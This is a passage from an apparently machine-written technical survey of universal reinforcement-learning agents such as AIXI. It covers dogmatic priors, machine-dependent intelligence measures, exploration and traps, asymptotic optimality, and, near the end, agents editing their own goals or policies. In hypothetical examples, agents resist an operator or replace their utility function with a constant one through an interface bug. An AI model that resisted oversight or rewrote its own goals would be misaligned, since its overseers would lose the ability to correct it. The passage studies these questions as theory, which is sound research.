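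The condition that π must be worth more than ε is needed because an agent with almost nothing to lose might gamble. With ε = 0.01, deviating from π could be worth up to 0.0099, so an agent that expected less than this from π might accept a 99% risk of permanent punishment. To change the agent's behavior by withholding reward, a supervisor would have to lower the reward it expects from π to about this level, and a smaller ε makes the level lower.

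This proof requires the mixture ξ to be a member of the class, since ν copies it. Many narrower classes don't contain their own mixture; a mixture of all computable environments, for example, is not computable. Leike removed the requirement by giving each environment a modified copy, which behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after any departure. The new prior moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its copy. Evidence may favour some environments over others, but while the agent follows π, each copy predicts exactly what its original predicts, so the copies keep a combined share of 1 − ε. The class only has to contain these copies. Any Bayesian agent is therefore vulnerable if its prior covers environments with permanent punishments and the theorist may reweight that prior freely.

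### AIXI as an imitator

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that AIXI can be made to imitate any computable policy. For any such policy and any tolerance, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value differs from the policy's value by less than the tolerance in every environment.

With γ = 0.99, an agent that copies π for its first 459 steps can differ from π in initial value by at most 0.01, because later rewards are heavily discounted. Only finitely many histories are that short, and π has positive value under ξ after each of them, since ξ includes an environment that gives reward 1 forever whatever the agent does. The threshold can therefore be set below the smallest of these values, though it may have to be very small. The dogmatic prior then makes the agent follow π for all 459 steps. If the agent has a finite lifetime, π doesn't need to be computable, because a finite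 table can list all its actions.

AIXI can imitate policies of gathering resources, doing nothing, resisting an operator or obeying one. A claim that AIXI will do one of these things therefore can't hold for every universal prior. It might hold for all priors of some narrower kind, but anyone making that claim has to specify the kind and explain why an agent would have such a prior.

### Intelligence measured on a chosen machine

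In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Leike and Hutter write it as the policy's average value under a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν)V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if the measure uses the same reference machine as the agent. If the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. An agent that minimises expected reward under ξ gets the lowest score. A computable policy can get arbitrarily close to that score by storing the minimiser's early actions in a table, and a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI take the actions in that table.

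The theorist can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior in the measure that scores it. Suppose AIXI's first action is a, and one environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is a and 1 forever otherwise. If a new universal prior gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores below 0.001 on the new measure, while every policy that starts with a different action scores above 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, and any chosen margin, there is a version of the measure on which the policy comes within that margin of the top score.

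*Universal Intelligence* had already acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, but said that the ranking of simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. A later experiment supports this. For *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness tested agents on random programs sampled from a simple universal machine. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and the results were qualitatively the same after a range of minor modifications to the machine. Legg and Veness called dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, but took some comfort that the first and only machine they tried gave sensible results.

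This is evidence that an ordinary machine doesn't rank practical learning programs perversely. It is weaker evidence about how AIXI would act on that machine, because AIXI would plan over every program at once, including any that penalize departures from some policy.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter also show that Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal under any universal prior, which seemed to give it a claim to optimality that didn't depend on the prior. But every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

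Suppose that another policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that produces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action π would take and reward 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π does better than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption.

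The environment is computable even if π isn't, since a program for it needs to store only one history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the argument works for much smaller classes of environments. Leike later extended the theorem to policies that choose their actions at random.

When the set of environments is this rich, some environment rewards exactly the feature that distinguishes a policy from a supposed improvement. Ranking policies therefore requires weighting the environments, and the weights depend on the machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Meulemans and colleagues cite the dogmatic prior as a reason AIXI may never converge to acting optimally.

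### Accurate predictions about the agent's own policy

A dogmatic agent can still predict well. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth with probability 1, and a dogmatic prior doesn't slow this convergence. Since ν and ξ agree on everything that happens under π, the mixture ξ′ makes the same forecasts as ξ as long as the agent follows π. An observer who checked only those forecasts could not distinguish the dogmatic agent from one that followed π under the original prior.

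Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Suppose a policy gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Under the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI earns an average reward of one third, less than the one half it would earn by guessing at random. If the sequence is computable and deterministic, the agent eventually learns to predict which of its answers will be wrong, but it still gives them because it expects to receive no further reward if it changes one.

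Similarly, an agent that chooses repeatedly among slot machines can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average, and an agent that moves between states can get stuck in any loop with a positive expected reward. In each case the agent accurately estimates the reward from its habit, but its estimate for every alternative still depends on a threat it has never tested.

### How extreme the dogmatic prior is

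The dogmatic prior is a very large contamination of ξ. When the contaminant's share is 1/1.01 (about 99%), the bound on lost value rises to 100, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1. Someone who studies robustness by moving only a tenth or a fifth of the prior weight would not come across this prior.

The change is small when measured in program length. Leike and Hutter calculate how many extra bits each machine needs to run the other's programs. The dogmatic machine needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run the original machine's programs, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 20 bits for ε = 0.000001. For the original machine to run the dogmatic machine's programs, the compiler has to describe the original machine, π and ε. The description of π is very short for a policy as simple as "do nothing".

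With ε = 0.01, every environment keeps at least 1/101 of its former weight. A forecaster who switched from ξ to ξ′ would lose at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, over a sequence of any length. Such a difference counts as a negligible constant under the invariance theorem, but it can determine every action an agent takes.

A rule against long compilers would exclude the indifference prior for long-lived agents, because the indifference machine needs m extra bits to run the original machine's programs. It would not exclude the dogmatic prior for a simple policy, or a third bad prior that Leike calls the Gödel prior, whose machine needs no extra bits to run those programs.

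The Gödel prior affects AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl uses a policy only if it can find a proof, in a fixed formal system such as standard arithmetic, that the policy never overstates its own value. Leike's machine first spends some time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like the original. But arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't find a proof that rules out the impossible value. As a result, no policy passes the test and AIXItl never acts.

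The 99% share in the dogmatic prior is a worst-case figure. The theorem has to cover a policy worth barely more than ε and an alternative that might be worth 1. In a particular decision the agent may have much less to gain by leaving. Let V be the value of following π under the base prior and W the best value available to an agent that leaves now. If the punishing environment has share δ, leaving is worth (1 − δ)W and conforming is worth at least V. The agent therefore conforms whenever

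δ > 1 − V/W.

| Value of following the policy (V) | Best value of leaving it (W) | Share above which the agent conforms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.801 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.833 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 99% |

The 4% row is the two-option problem, and the last row is the extreme case that the theorem has to cover. A small share for the punishing environment keeps the agent on the chosen policy only while the gap between V and W stays small. That share doesn't change, but the agent may learn things that make leaving the policy look more attractive.

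The same arithmetic applies to safety arguments. If an argument shows only that resisting a change would be slightly better than allowing it, a threat with a prior weight of one in a thousand may be enough to reverse the conclusion. If resisting would double the agent's expected reward, the threat would need half the prior weight.

### Agents that dogmatic priors cannot hold

Hutter proved that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it always looks exactly one step ahead. Leike and Hutter explain that such a short-sighted agent has no reason to fear eternal punishment. Their theorem guarantees that the agent follows the chosen policy only while that policy's value exceeds ε. To a far-sighted agent, a policy that gets every third bit right is worth about one third at every step, well above ε. An agent that counts only the next reward values the same policy at almost nothing whenever it foresees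 a wrong answer. It then gives up almost nothing by choosing the other answer, and the reward it receives refutes the punishing environment.

Dogmatic priors also fail if the prior includes no permanent punishment. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next step. It is ergodic if the agent keeps returning to its starting state whatever policy it follows. An ergodic process contains no traps, so reweighting a prior over such processes can't produce a threat of permanent punishment. If the agent's horizon also grows without limit, the reward lost by trying something new becomes small compared with the future reward at stake, and a Bayesian agent's value converges to the best possible. Under geometric discounting the horizon doesn't grow, because the agent looks equally far ahead at every age.

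Leike notes that the restriction must apply to the agent's prior. An agent with a universal prior can remain dogmatic even in an ergodic world, because its prior still includes non-ergodic ones. The exception is also of limited use for safety arguments, because many of them concern death, shutdown or irreversible damage.

### The search for a natural machine

Genewein and colleagues describe the universal prior as motivated from first principles and not arbitrary. Those principles may justify preferring short programs, but they don't determine which machine to use when measuring length. Leike and Hutter suggest treating the machines behind their bad priors as unnatural, which raises the question of what makes a machine natural.

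In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to distinguish natural universal machines from unnatural ones. His example is a string of a million coin flips. On an ordinary machine, random input produces this string with a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints the string if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal but gives the string a probability of more than one half. It can emulate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate it. Müller therefore proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to emulate.

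Müller tried to measure how natural each universal machine is by imagining a random walk. Feeding random bits to a universal machine makes it emulate one machine after another. If the walk spent a stable long-run fraction of its time at each machine, that fraction would be the measure, and averaging over machines would give a prior that didn't depend on the choice of machine. Müller proved that no such fractions exist. There is an infinite chain of universal machines in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i, and a walk that starts on this chain has at least a 28.8% chance of never leaving it.

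Some restricted sets of machines do have stable fractions, but different sets give different answers. Müller also attributes the failure to a more general ambiguity. One can rename all the output strings by any computable rule, and the theory gives no basis for preferring the old names. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for the same reason.

Even if the idea had worked, it might not have excluded dogmatic priors. The dogmatic machine for a simple policy can emulate the original machine with about 7 bits, and the original can emulate the dogmatic machine with little more than a description of the original and the policy. Neither is as hard to emulate as Müller's second machine.

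Leike and Hutter consider a more modest proposal, requiring short compilers to and from some standard machine, but acknowledge that this only moves the problem to the choice of standard. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats another suggestion, by Legg and Hutter, to pick the universal machine with the fewest states. That rule is definite, but a machine can often need fewer states if it has more symbols, so the choice of machine depends on how one counts states and symbols.

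Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, define the prior relative to an "information vantage point" instead of seeking an absolute standard of simplicity. The vantage point is a universal machine that can look up everything already available to the learner, such as software libraries or a snapshot of the web. If another programming language suits the problem better, a short program can fetch it, so the initial choice of machine matters less. They prove that, up to a machine-dependent constant, a rival predictor can outperform one using this prior only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks.

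This answer works well for forecasting but doesn't solve the problem for agents. The theorem limits total log loss, and the 6.7 bits that a dogmatic prior can add to that loss are well within a constant of this kind. Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of universal priors can also reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data. Any two Solomonoff priors agree about which events have probability zero, and a standard theorem then implies that their forecasts converge with probability 1. A separate objection is that no computer can calculate a Solomonoff prior, and the usual reply is that computers can approximate one. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these two replies can't be used together.

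The argument relies on a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, we can write a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the prior is, but the prior never comes to predict it and gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations to a Solomonoff prior may rule out different ones.

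In an example from Neth, one prior treats each bit as a fair coin flip and another gives probability 1 to every bit being zero. If the data are all zeros, the coin-flip prior will always give the next zero a probability of one half, while the other will give it a probability of 1. Neth also cites a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

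One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but Neth answers that this builds in a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Another reply is that an agent could hold the incomputable prior and use approximations only for calculation. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can't compute.

Neth shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but does not show that sensible approximations usually diverge. The coin-flip prior is not a serious approximation to Solomonoff's. Even without this result, convergence was not enough for agents, because it never covered what would happen if the agent departed from its policy. If the agent is also computable, two reasonable versions of it may permanently disagree even about what they both observe.

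### Correcting a bad prior through training

Another possible remedy is to correct a bad prior through a supervised learning phase, in which an operator overrides some of the agent's choices so that it gathers evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid. This works immediately against Leike and Hutter's prior, because the punishing environment gives probability zero to any positive reward after a departure from π. A single forced departure followed by a positive reward therefore rules out that environment and leaves the agent with the original mixture ξ.

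Other dogmatic priors would survive training. For example, an environment could copy ξ throughout training and punish only departures from π that occur after training ends. The agent sees nothing in training that distinguishes this environment from ξ, so their relative weights don't change. Longer training hardly helps. The environment's program has to specify when the punishment starts, but a number up to a million takes only about 20 bits, and doubling the length of training adds about one more. A learning phase can remove many unfounded expectations of punishment, but the designer still needs a prior that gives little weight to environments where punishment is delayed.

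The operator also has to decide which actions to force. Trying an action that might be a trap could cause the damage the operator wants to avoid, but if the operator leaves it out of training, the agent's belief about that action still comes from the prior. If the prior leads the agent to wrongly expect a large reward from a catastrophic act, the agent would still expect it after training, because a careful operator would not let it try the act. Agents that explore on their own can also escape dogmatic priors, but they have no operator to rule out the most dangerous experiments.

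## Whether the agent explores enough, and whether exploring is safe

A dogmatic prior stops an agent from exploring by making it expect punishment if it explores. Ordinary priors also stop exploration eventually, even when the agent expects no punishment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can end up with less than the best available reward and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior.

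Leike gives a short version of the proof. In an environment μ, the agent has two actions. The familiar action gives a reward of ½ at every step. The exploratory action leads into a corridor with no reward, which takes up almost all of the future the agent cares about, and then back to the start. Suppose a Bayesian agent entered the corridor infinitely often. Its value at those moments would approach zero, and so would its estimate of that value, because on-policy estimates converge to the truth. But μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so μ's posterior weight is at least its prior weight w(μ). The agent could get a reward of ½ at every step in μ by staying out of the corridor, so the value it expects can't fall below w(μ)/2. This contradicts the estimate approaching zero, so after some step t₀ the agent never enters the corridor again.

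Consider a second environment that matches μ up to t₀ and from then on gives a reward of 1 each time the agent takes the exploratory action. The agent has the same history there, so it keeps collecting ½ and stays ½ below the best value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The proof uses only w(μ) > 0, so it covers every prior that includes all computable environments. The choice of prior affects when the agent stops exploring, and therefore which environments it fails in.

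*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through a small example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of ½. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability ½ to action 1 never giving a reward and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each possible starting step i = 0, 1, 2, .... The discount factor is 0.9. At step 0, action 1 has a one-in-four chance of already giving a reward, so trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward drops to 1/103. Another try at any later step is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from staying with action 0, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

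In general, after a failed try at step t, the probability that there is anything left to find is 1/(t+3). With a discount factor of 0.9, trying again can't be worthwhile once this probability is below 1/11, which happens after any failure later than step 8. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 1/101, and the agent may keep trying until about step 98. The more patient agent may explore for longer, but it still stops eventually, so both agents would miss the change if action 1 started giving rewards at step 1,000.

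### What asymptotic optimality requires

The shortfall of a policy π after history h is V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h), where μ is the true environment and V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from that point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over all steps so far goes to zero with probability 1. It is optimal in mean if its expected shortfall goes to zero.

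The weak and in-mean versions of optimality both allow infinitely many serious mistakes. An agent can be optimal in mean if the probability of a mistake shrinks to zero, and weakly optimal if the share of time it spends on mistakes shrinks to zero. Neither property implies the other.

To meet any of these standards in all computable environments, an agent has to explore infinitely often, because a better option might appear at any time. Because a reward might come only at the end of a long sequence of actions, each exploration also has to last for an effective horizon, the number of steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal under these conditions. A randomised policy, by contrast, can explore with probability 1/t at step t, which makes it explore infinitely often even though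 that probability goes to zero.

Leike points out that if another policy explores enough, a Bayesian agent learns enough from the resulting history to act optimally. Bayesian learning itself therefore doesn't prevent asymptotic optimality, so the agents that regain it keep the Bayesian posterior and change the rule for choosing actions.

### Three rules for when to explore

Lattimore's BayesExp explores to gain information, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its posterior after exploring and its current posterior. Whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold, it explores for one effective horizon, using the most informative policy it can find. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The threshold falls over time, but if the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so exploration still becomes rarer.

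In the two-option problem, one try would settle whether the untried option is a trap, so the expected information gain equals the agent's current uncertainty. At a trap probability of 0.02, this is 0.14 bits. The gain stays the same while the agent sticks to the known option, but the threshold keeps falling, so BayesExp eventually tries the other one. At a trap probability of 0.5, the gain would be one bit and BayesExp would try the option sooner. At 0.98, the gain is 0.14 bits again, because the rule gives learning that an option is a trap the same weight as learning that it is safe.

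In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. This lets it explore without measuring information. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the method is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments and any prior that gives the true environment positive weight.

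Leike's thesis explains the idea by sorting environments into three groups. The first contains environments whose best policy is also nearly best in the true environment, so the agent does well when it draws one of them. The second contains environments that predict too much reward. When the agent draws one of these, it follows the recommended policy, receives less reward than predicted and lowers that environment's weight. The third contains environments that predict too little reward. Following the best policy for one of these may not lower its weight, but the weight falls when the agent draws from the first group and earns more than that environment predicted. The true environment belongs to the first group and its posterior weight doesn't go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing from that group.

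*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers expeditions of every length, where an m-step expedition is a plan for the next m steps that maximises expected information gain. At each step, Inq takes the next action of such an expedition with a probability proportional to its expected gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)). It decides at random at each step whether to continue an expedition, because committing to long expeditions would cause a large shortfall every time one began.

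Inq can gain only a finite amount of information in total, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. This can happen only if even the most informative expeditions would yield almost no new information. By then, Inq accurately predicts the results of every course of action over any fixed number of steps, so its ordinary reward-maximising choices are nearly optimal.

| Agent | Guarantee | Conditions besides positive weight on the truth |
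|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | Finite-entropy prior; effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| Inq | Strong | Finite-entropy prior; effective horizon stays bounded |

Cohen and colleagues meet the entropy condition by weighting each environment in proportion to 2^−(1+ε)K(ν), for any ε > 0, instead of the usual 2^−K(ν). Leike, Lattimore and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent keeps drawing environments that send it on a fruitless two-step detour, and halfway through each detour its shortfall is at least a fixed amount. They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues and some later writers say it is.

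None of these guarantees includes a time limit. At each step, Inq follows a five-step expedition with probability at most 1/150, so its chance of completing one through five such decisions in a row is at most about 1 in 76 billion. The prior also still affects speed. Under a dogmatic prior that puts 99% of its weight on the punishing environment, Thompson sampling draws that environment 99 times out of 100, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the agent can follow each draw for hundreds of steps.

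Exploring can also lose a lot of reward when nothing dangerous is involved. Leike and colleagues describe a class of n slot-machine problems with n + 1 arms each. The first arm always pays 1 − ε. One of the other arms, different in each problem, pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. For small ε, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm every time and loses εn over n steps. Thompson sampling searches for the arm that pays 1, trying about n/2 arms on average and losing about n/2. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 and Thompson sampling loses about 500.

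### A universal agent without a world model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that has no prior over environments. For each available action, it uses a Bayesian mixture of "return-predictors" to directly forecast its discounted reward over the following steps, and it takes the action with the highest forecast. With a small constant probability τ, it picks an action at random instead. Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance ε > 0, suitable settings bring AIQI's shortfall below ε in the long run, with probability 1.

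The proof requires more of the prior than positive weight on the true environment. The mixture must include the predictor that correctly describes AIQI's rewards in that environment. Those rewards depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the mixture, so the class of predictors in the mixture must contain a correct description of an agent built from that class. Kim and Lee show that this is possible using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program with the oracle must then also be able to simulate the environment. The same proof technique works for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, if it also explores at random.

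AIQI can't learn as well from a history generated by another policy as from its own. From the other policy's history, it learns how much reward its options bring when that policy continues afterwards, which may be a poor guide to its own best choice. AIXI, by contrast, learns to act optimally from such a history whenever some policy could.

### Trying everything

An agent that never stops exploring will eventually explore the dangerous options too. Cohen and colleagues (2020) show that if a recognisable situation occurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow any given computable policy from that situation for any given number of consecutive steps m, and will do so infinitely many times.

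The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. To prove the theorem for a single action, suppose the agent takes that action in the recurring situation only n times. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has taken the action n + 1 times, and then gives reward 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent's entire history is the same in both. In the second environment, the agent is always one action away from perfect reward but never takes it, so its shortfall doesn't go to zero and it isn't asymptotically optimal. The proof extends to longer sequences by adding one action at a time.

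Suppose that some computable policy, started from a recurring situation, destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% within k steps. The agent will follow this policy repeatedly, so its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The agent can avoid destruction only if these opportunities eventually end for good. Cohen and colleagues call an agent whose opportunities have ended incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it had no means of destroying itself. For weakly optimal agents, they prove the same result for opportunities that make up a positive share of all time steps.

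The assumption about heaven matters little for the known agents. According to Cohen and colleagues, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything whether or not the assumption holds. AIQI is built to try everything. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, Kim and Lee's theorem allows an exploration rate τ of up to 0.0001. If the agent had two actions and one of them was fatal at every step, random exploration at that rate would kill it after 20,000 steps on average.

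Cohen and colleagues also ran a small test on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents' prior assigned each cell a one-in-four chance of containing a trap, so if anything they overestimated the danger. Approximate versions of BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling still explored until they fell into traps.

The imaginary heaven in the proof is the counterpart of the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior, but with reward instead of punishment. A Bayesian agent weighs this possibility against everything else it believes, and can ignore it if its weight is one in a billion. An asymptotically optimal agent can't, because its guarantee has to hold in that environment too, however small the weight.

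### Why a guarantee for every prior conflicts with safety from traps

In the two-option problem, an agent cannot guarantee both that it will find the better option and that it will avoid a trap. If it tries the uncertain option, it may be trapped, and if it never does, it may miss the extra reward. No rule for processing the history can remove this conflict, because until the agent tries the option, the history is the same whether the option is good or a trap. For a Bayesian agent acting alone, the prior therefore determines which risk it takes.

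Asymptotic optimality settles the matter by counting only one of the two losses. It compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent that misses the better option has a permanent shortfall of 0.05. Inside a trap, every policy earns 0, so the agent has no shortfall and counts as optimal, even though it has lost the 0.80 it already had. The 2019 paper on Inq acknowledges this with the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and satisfies the definition from then on.

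Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the beginning, so it includes reward lost through exploring. But no agent can keep regret low in every environment. Leike repeats an example of Hutter's in which one of two first actions leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and a second environment swaps them. Whichever action the agent takes first, it would get reward 0 forever in one of the two environments.

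Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets certain conditions. Recoverable means roughly that an agent can make up for any past behaviour by switching to the best policy. This assumption rules out traps, but the agent can't check it without trying actions that might be traps.

Restricting the prior to environments where dangerous actions come with warning signs would help, but then the agent's safety depends on the real environment having those signs. The alternative is for the agent to learn about dangers without experimenting, for example from a mentor who already knows which actions to avoid.

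AIXI's reluctance to explore looks more sensible in this light, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Under the base prior in the two-option problem, AIXI accepts a 2% chance of permanent ruin for a gain of 0.05 per step. Every Bayesian agent with a universal prior explores too little in some environment, but whether it explores too little or too much in the actual environment depends on which universal prior it has.

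### How much a wrong prior costs over a limited time

Results about the limit are also of little use for judging an agent that has only a few decisions to make. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. Giving the truth a tiny positive weight helps little there, because the site doesn't have time to correct the rest of its prior.

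*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) measures the effect in a simple setting with two actions, two candidate models and no traps. Let p be the prior probability of the true model and T the number of choices. In the worst case, regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. Reducing p from 1/100 to 1/10,000 therefore multiplies the first expression by ten, but adds only 6.6 bits to the limit on a forecaster's total log loss.

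To prove that regret can be this high, Liu and Li use a problem similar to the two-option problem. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ under both models, so the agent learns nothing from taking it. The other gives a reward of 1 with slightly higher probability under the true model and slightly lower probability under the rival. When p is low, Thompson sampling mostly draws the rival, so the agent mostly takes the uninformative action and keeps its mistaken belief. Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little, even though it explores enough in the limit.

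If the prior gives the true model a low probability, the data are unlikely to push it much lower. Liu and Li prove that when the true model generates the data, the expected value of 1/pₜ, the inverse of that model's posterior probability, stays constant. The chance that the model's probability ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is therefore at most one in ten. Their upper bounds on regret also require that no single observation can shift the odds between the models by more than a fixed factor. The two-option problem violates this condition because one try reveals which model is true.

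Simchowitz and colleagues allow any number of actions and any two priors. If the total variation distance between the correct prior and the agent's prior is d, and the average rewards of different actions differ by at most B, then using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward of Thompson sampling over H steps by at most

2H² · d · B.

One factor of H arises because the agent has H chances to act differently than it would have under the correct prior. The other arises because a single different action can affect every later reward. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the square is unavoidable in the worst case. They also extend the result almost unchanged to partially observable decision problems, which can contain traps.

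If B = 1 and the contamination is 1%, then d is at most 0.01, and the bound after 10 steps is 2 out of a possible 10 units of reward. After 50 steps, the bound is 50 out of a possible 50, so it no longer excludes anything.

An agent that plans exactly does better than one that uses Thompson sampling. Its expected loss under the correct prior is at most 2H · d · B, by the argument behind the earlier bound on contaminated priors. This bound grows only linearly with H and is 1 unit after 50 steps. The exact planner changes its behaviour only when the change looks worthwhile under its own prior, whereas a Thompson sampling agent acts on whichever environment it draws, without weighing how much it would lose if that environment were wrong.

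Simchowitz and colleagues point out that some Bayesian algorithms are even less stable than Thompson sampling. If an algorithm always picks a certain action when the prior gives any weight to that action being best, an arbitrarily small change to the prior can reverse its behaviour. Asymptotic optimality requires something similar in the long run, since the agent must eventually act on possibilities of any positive weight.

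## Whether the agent accepts changes to its own policy or goals

An agent that can rewrite its own code could delete the exploration rule its designers gave it, or replace its goal with an easier one. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would leave its goals alone, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem and identified cases where it fails.

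In the model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that specifies the policy that will choose the agent's next action. An agent that never modifies itself specifies its current policy every time. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next policy is an optimal one for that function. (A utility function gives each history a number between 0 and 1. Reward is the special case in which that number is the latest reward received.) The model allows any change at any step, which overstates what a real machine could do. An agent that declines to modify itself under these conditions would also decline if it had fewer ways to do it.

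### Three ways of valuing a change

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns reward for playing legally and winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, and 0.1 if it stops caring about the game.

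A hedonistic agent judges the future by the goals it will have at the time. It values the edit at 1 and playing chess at 0.6, so it makes the edit. In the worst case, the agent ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its maximal utility.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its current goals, but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions even if it edits that policy or those goals. It values making the edit and not making it equally, at 0.6, so it may make the edit by accident. Designers who treat the agent as separate from its world typically build agents of this kind.

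A realistic agent also judges the edit by its current goals, but it takes into account that the edited policy will choose its moves. It values the edit at 0.1 and refuses it.

The three agents differ because each calculates value differently, and the prior plays no part. The hedonistic agent reaches the highest possible value by making its utility constant, whatever it believes about the world. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes to its code under any belief that doesn't account for them.

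### Why the realistic agent keeps its goals under almost any belief

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's belief has full support, meaning that it gives every possible percept a positive probability after every history and action. It also assumes that the belief and the utility function are modification-independent. For the belief, this means that the probability of a percept may depend on what the agent has done in the world, but not on which policies the agent has named.

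Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy it later adopts will act just as well in every situation the agent actually reaches, judged by the original utility function and belief.

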